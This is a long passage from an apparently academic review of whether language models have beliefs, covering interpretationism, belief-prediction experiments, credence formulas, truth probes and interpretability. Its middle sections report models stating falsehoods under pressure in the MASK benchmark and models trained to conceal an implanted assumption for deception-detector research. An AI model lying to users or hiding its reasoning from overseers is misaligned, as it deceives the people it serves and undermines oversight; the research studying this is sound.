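Lederman and Mahowald begin with the opposite view, that a language model is like a photocopier or a library. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the copy was made by accident, because whoever wrote the original was referring to him. They argue that much of a model's new text can get its meaning in a similar way, without the model having beliefs or intentions. The model's words come from human writing, and it combines them into sentences that make sense because its training text made sense.

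They then asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the backlash against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

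When people introduce a name, they normally intend it to refer to someone. If we assume GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can explain its text easily and predict its answers to further questions, for example that Starlight was born in Arras. An interpretationist counts the success of such predictions as evidence that the model has this intention.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a person's intentions, rather than the model's, could explain why the name refers to Robespierre. They doubt that the intentions of the raters in RLHF explain it, because they expect that models without that training could do the task too. The user's intentions aren't essential either, since a random text generator could have produced the same prompt. It might be enough that a reader takes the name to refer to Robespierre, but then words that the wind formed in sand would seem to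 have meaning too.

Their evidence is thin, because they report only one example and did not search the training text for the name. They only expect that models would pass a harder version, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. A find-and-replace program could also put "Marion Starlight" into a biography of Robespierre without intending anything. But a model, unlike the program, could often answer a question that the biography doesn't cover. That wider range of behaviour matters more to the interpretationist's case than the invented name does.

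Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have attitudes. They don't think having attitudes would make models very special, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

### What "quasi-belief" leaves open

Many people accept that attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, but doubt that the beliefs are real. David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets them describe the behaviour without settling whether the model really has beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that it is Thursday if interpreting it as having that belief makes sense of its behaviour and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases.

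Interpretationists will say that a quasi-belief is a belief. People who think belief also requires consciousness, the right history or the right internal states can agree that a model has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it believes anything.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that explanations using quasi-beliefs are hollow and psychological in name only. He describes quasi-attitudes as lacking the thought or experience that accompanies real ones. But Chalmers's definition does not require quasi-attitudes to lack these. People's behaviour can be interpreted in the same way, so people have quasi-beliefs as well as beliefs.

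DeVita is right that we can't tell how a system produces its behaviour from the fact that it has quasi-beliefs. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up all its replies, would have as many quasi-beliefs about a topic as the people who wrote the replies. But a language model doesn't automatically have quasi-beliefs, because its answers might be too inconsistent for us to predict them from any set of beliefs.

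### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested this by trying to predict a model's answers to some questions from its answers to others. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

| Domain | The unknown in each case | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
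| Social science | Whether the average result of an experiment was higher in Condition A than in Condition B | Which condition to follow up first |

The patients came from a US health survey, the games were transcripts of matches between language models, and the experiments were real survey experiments. The study tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and each answered 16 separate prompts about each case.

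Three of the prompts asked how likely the unknown was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a simple decision. The other 12 set four decision problems in three different ways each. For a kidney patient, one set of three went like this:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs nine times as much as screening a healthy person.
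- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet gains $9p-(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 10%. The cost rule has the same cut-off, so someone who cares only about the average result would give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to this:

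$$\text{odds of choosing "yes"} = \left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to choose either option, and $\beta$ is how sharply its choices depend on $z$. Suppose $z$ is 20% for a patient and $t$ is 10%. The fraction in brackets is then 2.25. If $\beta$ is 5, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model recommends screening 98% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.2, it does so only 54% of the time, so knowing its degree of belief hardly helps you predict its choice.

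They estimated the thresholds and slopes on one group of cases. In another group, they worked out $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions.

### How well one number predicted the answers

The main measure was the concordance index, which looks at pairs of patients to whom a model responded differently, for instance by recommending screening for only one. The index is the share of these pairs that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

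A flexible enough formula can fit almost any behaviour it was fitted to, so the results on unfamiliar problems are more impressive. Smolin and Wilder left out one of the three ways of setting a problem, such as the bets, and predicted those answers from the other two. They also left out a whole domain, and then a domain and a way of setting the problem together. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they became significantly worse.

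You could therefore study how a strong model decides about werewolves and survey experiments, read its other answers about a kidney patient, and predict well whether it would bet that the patient has the disease. Someone who knew only that the model predicts text would have trouble doing that.

Asking a model directly for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one number gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the model's other answers. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came close to following the thresholds in the prompts. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models can still have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities.

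The data include only the cases in which all 16 of a model's answers were readable. This filter removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the remaining cases may not be typical. It removed almost no cases for the strongest models.

Predictability roughly followed the models' ranking on a general index of capability. A good benchmark score is therefore some evidence that a model's answers fit together the way beliefs do, even though the benchmarks weren't designed to measure that. With nine models, the trend can't be very precise.

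### What a yes-or-no unknown cannot show

A hospital's risk calculator could pass the kidney test perfectly by computing a probability from data such as the patient's age and blood pressure, then comparing it with each threshold to give 16 consistent answers. Few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. The language models' one advantage over the calculator was that they could also handle werewolves and survey experiments from descriptions in ordinary language. But the same kind of calculation could in principle produce their answers in every domain.

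Beliefs also combine with one another, but the experiment had only one unknown per case. A doctor who believes a patient has kidney disease will expect certain blood results, worry about some drugs, and change her mind if the tests come back normal. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether the models' answers would change in these ways, and they say future work should go beyond one-off decisions.

The results are even weaker evidence about desires and intentions, because most of the decision prompts supplied the goal. A model that bets correctly when told the payoffs has followed the instructions, but that doesn't show what it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. The test also doesn't measure whether the beliefs are true, since a model that consistently overestimated everyone's risk could still be very predictable.

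Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. But the results count heavily against a different sceptical claim, that a model's answers are too disconnected for it to be useful to describe the model as having beliefs. That claim is false for highly capable models on problems like these.

### Calculating a credence from "yes" and "no"

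Hofweber and colleagues propose a more direct way to measure how strongly a model believes something, called its credence. You ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of every way the model might agree, such as "yes", "yeah" or "indeed". You do the same for every way it might disagree. Then

$$cr(p)=\frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent}+\text{dissent}}$$

Suppose you ask a model whether goldfish can remember things for months. Replies that agree have a total probability of 0.72, replies that disagree have 0.18, and replies that do neither, like "I can't help with that," have 0.10. The model's credence is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. The evasive replies are left out because a model that often avoids a topic would otherwise seem to doubt everything about it. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If those are 0.60 and 0.17,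 the shortcut gives about 0.78.

They leave out replies like "I am quite sure that they can" because they want to check whether a model expresses the right amount of confidence. If such phrases helped determine the credence, that check would be partly circular.

Nothing in the formula forces a model's credences to be consistent. Asked whether it is *false* that goldfish can remember for months, the same model might have a credence of 0.60, so that its credences in a claim and its opposite add up to 1.40. We can show that this is a defect by adding up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

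| Credences in the claim and its opposite | Error if the claim is true | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever goldfish are like. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that inconsistent credences always have a consistent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues think this gives a model a reason to be consistent only if it aims at the truth, and they think most pretrained models do not.

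The formula also assumes that a model's probability of saying "yes" reflects how sure it is, but training can change one without the other. Yao and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the leads of correct answers in the models they studied. If a lead grew from 1 to 5 on the log-odds scale, the credence would rise from 0.73 to 0.99, even if the model had learned nothing new about the question.

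The formula fails for a model that lies. A model that answers like a dishonest car dealer might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether a car is accident-free, whatever the car's records show. The formula would then assign the model a credence of 0.95 that the car is accident-free. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and say that they are measuring only *revealed* belief. To detect a lie, you need evidence of what the model believes from a source other than the suspect answer.

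### Beliefs under pressure

One way to get that evidence is to ask again when the model has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact. In a typical example, a "pressure prompt", such as a request for a misleading press statement, gave the model a reason to state a falsehood. The researchers also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers were consistent, the researchers counted them as the model's belief.

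This separates honesty, which is whether a model's statement matches its belief, from accuracy, which is whether its belief matches the facts. Suppose that the topic is whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't:

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not visible | Not visible | Yes | Yes |
| Not visible | Visible | No | Yes |
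| Visible | Visible | Yes | No |
| Visible | Not visible | No | No |
| Inconsistent | Visible | Not counted as a lie | No clear belief |

In the fourth row, the statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the answer the model gave without pressure.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was clearly honest more than 46% of the time, since models also often avoided answering. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

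Another language model classified the answers, and its final results agreed with human labels in 86% of a sample of 150. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and then asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements. Its admissions matched their labels in 84% of cases, but this second check is weaker support than it seems because it is close to asking the neutral question again.

Two assumptions matter more. The benchmark treats the neutral answer as the sincere one, so a model that told the same lie every time would count as honest. Lying also requires an intention to mislead, and Ren and colleagues built that intention into the situations instead of measuring it. A model that writes a false press statement on request has contradicted its neutral answer, but it could be following writing instructions without aiming to deceive readers. The results are good evidence that a model's statements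 can depart from its quasi-beliefs, but much weaker evidence of what it intends.

### Chess computers and vacuum cleaners

DeVita's main objection to interpretationism is that it attributes mental states too freely. You can interpret the chess computer Deep Blue as knowing how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner as wanting a clean floor. He thinks these descriptions make sense of the behaviour but are not true.

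People usually reply by comparing explanations, as with the apple. A simple robot vacuum's rules, such as turning when it hits something, are a better guide to what it will do than a desire for cleanliness, which would not explain why it cleans a spotless room. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted in 1979 that people could ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, but he thought doing so was most useful for machines whose workings are hard to see.

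The reply is less convincing for Deep Blue. Most people could best predict its next move by assuming that it wanted to win and could see a threat to its queen. Interpretationists may have to accept that it had a few beliefs, all of them about chess. That seems acceptable to me only if "beliefs" means quasi-beliefs, but there is no agreed definition of belief that would show that Deep Blue had none.

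DeVita would replace belief with a neutral description in which a system takes a query, finds the relevant information, and produces an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. This is very close to Smolin and Wilder's $z$. He and an interpretationist could make the same predictions about a model, so their disagreement is in large part about whether "belief" is a misleading name for what they both describe.

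### Two interpretations of the same answer

Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives a patient's chance of kidney disease as 40% but declines a bet that gains two points if the patient has it and loses one if not. The bet gains points on average if the chance is above 33%. The model's real degree of belief may be below 33%. Or it may be 40%, and the model may decline because it minds losing a point more than 1.33 times as much as it values gaining one.

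More questions can help. If the model recommends screening when the rule is simply "screen at 33% or above", its degree of belief is probably above 33%, and risk aversion probably explains its response to the bet. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible explanation of the weaker models' answers.

Other pairs of belief and desire are harder to tell apart. A model that believes the goldfish myth and wants to be truthful will repeat it, and so will a model that knows the myth is false but wants to please a user who believes it. You could change what the user believes and see whether the answer changes. But a critic can always make an interpretation fit by adding another odd desire, so interpretationists prefer the simplest interpretation that fits the behaviour.

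If two interpretations fit a model's behaviour equally well, an interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which is correct. This is easy to accept if they differ only over whether the model's credence in a claim is 38% or 40%, but much harder if the model is honest but mistaken on one interpretation and deceptive on the other. Anyone who thinks there must be a fact in the second case has a reason to look for it in the model's internal states.

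### Do models mean what they write?

Most of a model's behaviour is text, and some philosophers deny that the text means anything. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. On their view, the name "Marion Starlight" in a model's output would not refer to anyone, even though it is natural to read it as if it did.

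*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output has meaning because of the intentions behind the model's design. Similarly, a thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the display is still about that temperature because the makers intended its numbers to be read that way. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.

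Interpretationists can also reject the premise that models lack intentions, since whether they have them is the point in dispute. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something, even though neural mechanisms produce their utterances.

A model could have beliefs even if the text it produces is meaningless. A dog can believe that its lead is behind the door without producing a meaningful sentence. But Hofweber and colleagues' formula would be hard to defend, because "yes" would no longer count as agreement. The model's actions, such as which flight it books when it has access to a booking system, would then be better evidence.

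### Role play

A model told to play Sherlock Holmes will write that it lives in Baker Street, but we wouldn't conclude that it believes this. Shanahan and two co-authors suggested in 2023 that we think of language models as role players more generally. On this view, the helpful assistant is another character, and the neutral questions in MASK may reveal only what that character would say.

Role play doesn't explain everything a model does, though. An actor who knows no medicine can sound like a doctor but can't diagnose a real patient. A model that plays a doctor and gives accurate diagnoses must have the information they require. But its statements about its own wishes, such as "I want to help you", could simply be part of the role, so they are weak evidence of desires unless the model's other behaviour fits them.

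You can look for what stays the same when the role changes. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the objective and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini seem to have had the same information but to have differed in how likely they were to stand by it under pressure.

### The network, the conversation or the persona

If a model has beliefs, it is not obvious which thing has them. Chalmers raised the question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin did so in *Where Is the Mind?* (2026). Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from this literature:

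- The network, meaning the trained weights, which may be running thousands of conversations at once.
- A single instance, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation.
- A persona, meaning the network while it is acting as a particular character.

If you tell a model in one conversation that your meeting has moved to Friday, it will plan around Friday in that conversation but not in any other. If the network were the only believer, it would have to both believe that the meeting is on Friday and have no belief about when it is. It seems more natural to attribute the belief to the instance in that conversation. The belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which appears in nearly every conversation, fits the network better.

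Smolin and Wilder tested how much beliefs vary between instances, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, each model reasoned five separate times about the unknown, without having to commit to a number. The researchers then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from which piece of reasoning came before each answer. For example, if answers averaged 10% after one piece of reasoning and 20% after another, with a typical spread of 5 points around each average, the reasoning would account for half of the variation.

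In a second experiment, they collected answers to all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. They could usually predict some answers from others that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case, so instances of one network tend to have similar beliefs. But the predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece.

This supports attributing some beliefs to instances, but it doesn't show that each instance is a separate believer. A doctor might also reach different estimates about the same patient on two mornings, and she would still be one person. However, her memory connects the two mornings, and separate conversations usually have no such connection. The experiment also didn't vary the persona, so it can't show whether a character has beliefs of its own.

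The choice affects what a score can be evidence for. Perplexity, win rates and MASK's lying rates are averages over many texts or conversations, so they describe the network, usually in its default persona. GPT-4o's 44.5% lying rate doesn't mean that any one instance lied in 44.5% of its statements. If beliefs and intentions belong to instances, you would have to examine a conversation to find out what the model believed or intended in it.

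## Can a model's internal states supply the evidence that the metrics lack?

When a model's behaviour could be either an honest mistake or deception, its internal states might show which it is. Functionalists have a separate reason to examine those states, because they hold that a state is a belief by virtue of its causal role. On that view, neither a test score nor the behaviour behind it settles whether a model has beliefs.

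Suppose two assistants each read an email about a meeting in Leeds on Thursday and book you on the 8:15 train. In the first, the email produces a state that represents the meeting as being on Thursday, and this state, together with a goal of getting you there on time, leads to the booking. The second, like Blockhead, looks up its response to the email in a huge stored list. They behave identically, but only the first has a state that functions as a belief.

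Models are also easier to look inside than people. You can find out whether someone thinks rain is likelier than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the dollar and might not want it, but that researchers can read every number inside the model and change any of them. They may underrate behavioural evidence a little, since the imaginary bets in Smolin and Wilder's study produced quite orderly answers, but no amount of good behaviour would distinguish the two assistants.

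### A Valentine's Day party in Smallville

The easiest internal states to inspect are the ones written in English. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to make and carry out plans. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a file of observations in English. A language model rates them for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day.

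One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a plain statement in a character's file is the best candidate for a belief, and a sentence beginning "You desire that" is the best candidate for a desire. Whether these really are beliefs and desires depends on the theory:

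| Theory | What it requires | Does the agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and plan in the right ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, plus a tendency to have certain conscious experiences | Only as a borderline case, if it isn't conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when it seems that the desire is satisfied | Not for desires, if it can't be conscious |

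Representationalism puts more weight on what is inside the agent. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises the conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use for desire: the state has a content that can be true or false, causal powers, and roughly the effects that common sense expects of a desire. The stored sentence about the party seems to meet all three. If you deleted it, the invitations would presumably stop. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

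The programmers made this case easy by designing the agent around files that work like beliefs and desires. But much of what the agent relies on isn't in the files. For example, the information that people come to parties if you invite them is stored as numbers somewhere in the network. An ordinary chat model may have no such files.

### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore test the language model itself, first for internal representations and then for robust dispositions to act. Passing the first test isn't enough, because a thermometer carries information about the temperature but has no goals.

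They take five conditions for representation from different theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, play a part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet all five.

Among other evidence for reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks (9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock). At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. For structure, they cite an experiment that gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with the direction of the 1. After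 examples that used only north and east, it answered correctly about south and west.

A model passes the second test if its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. A model that only produces text has few ways to act, and they leave open whether models pass.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it. This view is the basis for an objection to saying that language models have beliefs, since a model's weights are normally fixed after training. But its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, do respond to what you tell it. On Helton's view, what you have just told a model about your meeting could be one of its beliefs while its stored information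 about Canberra is not, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

### How a linear probe works

Much of the evidence about what activations represent comes from probes. A probe for truth works like this:

1. Researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and copy the activations from one of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. They often take the activations for the last token.
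3. They train a separate program, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations alone. The probe never sees the statements.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+b)}}$$

Here the $h$'s are the activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and $b$ is −0.5. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 has a total of 2, so the probe gives it an 88% chance of being true. One with activations of −0.5 and 1 has a total of −2.5 and gets 8%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's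 activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

Researchers also used probes on the Othello network from the first section, which had seen only lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. (These probes were more complicated than linear ones, but later work found that linear probes could do it too.)

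An accurate probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A doctor can tell from an X-ray that a patient once broke her arm, even if she has forgotten the break and it no longer affects what she does. The Othello network, for example, might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of the game during its own training and used them to compute the board from the moves.

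Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. If the model uses grammatical number, editing the representation of "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular should make "apple" more probable than "apples". The edits to the Othello network's board representation tested this in the same way and showed that the network used the information the probe had found.

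### Four standards for a belief-like state

An internal state isn't belief-like just because a model uses it, since a model also uses its representation of whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging how belief-like a state is, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state mostly marks true statements as true, on topics where the model should know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain it.

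*Coherence* means that the state is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The state should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". You can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is not.

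*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely for practical reasons. If a model kept track of truth differently for every topic, it would still have beliefs in a sense, but nobody could read them on a topic where the answer was unknown.

*Use* means that the state helps determine the output in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper when it is raining. If you push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence of use. But a belief's effects also depend on the model's goal. Having more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, with very different results.

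A state can do well on some of these standards and badly on others. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an open model. They found activations in a middle layer that were important for the model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and retrained that layer to produce "Rome" instead. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is good evidence that the model used the state. But it didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The original state was accurate and the model used it, but it failed on coherence because the edit changed the answer in one direction only.

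Early truth probes also failed on coherence. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their test statements, none of which contained a "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

More varied test statements would only partly solve the problem. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are nearly always widely believed or easy to check online. If the probe marks a popular falsehood as true, such as the myth that goldfish have very short memories, it could be detecting popularity, or it could be correctly detecting that the model believes the myth.

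### One truth direction or two

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models seem to represent truth as a direction in their activations. When the researchers shifted a statement's activations along this direction, the model changed whether it called the statement true or false. But the direction could differ even between closely related groups of statements, such as statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

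In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation, which Friedman and Duede describe. Models seem to have two truth directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Some made-up numbers show how this could mislead a probe:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
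| False, affirmative | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements could use the sum and get all of them right. It would then get every negated statement wrong and score 50% on an even mixture of the two kinds. A probe that used only the general direction would be right in all four rows.

An early probe's failure doesn't show that the model had no consistent representation of truth, because the researchers may have been reading the wrong direction. Bürger and colleagues argue that the general direction also works for new topics. In May 2026, Friedman and Duede also cited a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues as part of the work suggesting that researchers can overcome many of the earlier problems, though they still saw no consensus that models have beliefs. The evidence is weakest on whether models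 use these internal states in other tasks. Getting a model to relabel a statement as false falls far short of showing that it relies on the same state when it plans a journey or gives advice.

### Facts implanted by further training

If researchers could choose what a model believes, they would know what a probe ought to find. One way to try is to train the model on many documents written as if some false claim were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind had hoped that this would produce models with known beliefs (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025).

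Suppose the documents are invented news stories and vets' leaflets in which goldfish usually live for 90 years. If the model then answers "90 years" when asked how long goldfish live, it may have learned only that phrase. A model that held the claim more deeply would also tell a 60-year-old buyer that the fish will probably outlive her, and it wouldn't drop the claim as soon as someone questioned it.

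Smith and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues found that the training sometimes fails to implant a belief, more often when the claim is implausible. So a model that went through the training doesn't necessarily have the belief. Researchers have to check for it with the same methods they would use on any other model, so they can't assume they already know whether the model has the belief when they test those methods.

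In a useful variant, researchers implant a state that should affect the model's behaviour, then train the model not to reveal it. In one study that Smith and colleagues discuss, models learned to assume that the user was of a particular gender and not to reveal this assumption, but it still influenced their other replies. This is better evidence than a repeated sentence, because the state affects more than the statements the model was trained to produce.

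### Chalmers's thought log

Even a perfect truth probe would reveal only part of a model's psychology. Chalmers argues for *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

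His long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% credence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would have to be selective, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Napoleon was a dentist, and so on without end. Chalmers expects the project to take decades, and he finds gaps in each of the current methods:

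| Method | How it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment | Disrupt an answer, then restore parts of the computation to see which bring it back | Handles one fact at a time, chosen in advance |
| Probing | Train a classifier on activations | Needs known answers and doesn't obviously extend to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Convert activations into a much longer list in which few entries are active at once | Finds concepts more easily than propositions |
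| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that the model writes out | The text can leave out or misstate what influenced the answer |

Sparse autoencoders are the most promising method for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used one with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with only about 100 active at a time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own entries. But an entry for "sycophancy" might be active when the model is being sycophantic, even if the model has no thought about sycophancy.

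Finding a proposition in a model's internal states requires detecting how the model links concepts, as well as the concepts themselves. Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, then used a further probe to detect which name the model had linked to which country. They combined the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method works for simple facts of a few prescribed kinds, but it doesn't yet distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from wanting him to live there.

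As with quasi-beliefs, Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat counts as representing the temperature and having a goal. A complete thought log therefore wouldn't by itself show that a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats whether it has them as a further question, and thinks disputes about it will be at least partly about words.

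### Why sorting internal states requires behaviour

Friedman and Duede think the usual way of classifying a model's internal states starts in the wrong place. Researchers find a state, compare it with lists of the features of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classify it by the list it matches. But a state can match more than one list.

Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. An engineer may calculate as if a lift will always be full, because a mistake could kill someone, while believing that it is usually half empty. What she accepts guides her work, fits with her other assumptions and may apply in many areas, so it could do well on standards like Herrmann and Levinstein's. You can tell acceptance from belief by changing the stakes. If you ask her to bet on how many people will be in the lift tomorrow, she won't bet that it will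 be full.

A probe trained on statements labelled true or false has no examples of the difference between belief and acceptance to learn from. Friedman and Duede say that working out the right examples would be a research project in itself. Someone would also have to decide, from how models behave as the stakes change, which examples are beliefs and which are acceptances. Friedman and Duede don't prove that no probe could detect the difference.

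Intentions present a similar problem. Williams notes that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the last word while "cat", another rhyme that would fit, still influences the line. Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" in the way that someone who intended to use it would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second option open when they plan, so the influence of "cat" could be part of a sensible plan. To tell whether it is, you would need to see what the model does in other situations, such as when "hat" stops being available.

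The general argument comes from neuroscience. Some fish use electric fields to find objects in the dark, and they adjust these fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers first studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching fish hunt, they realised that signals from prey reach a much smaller area of the body. When they applied signals to a similarly small area, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

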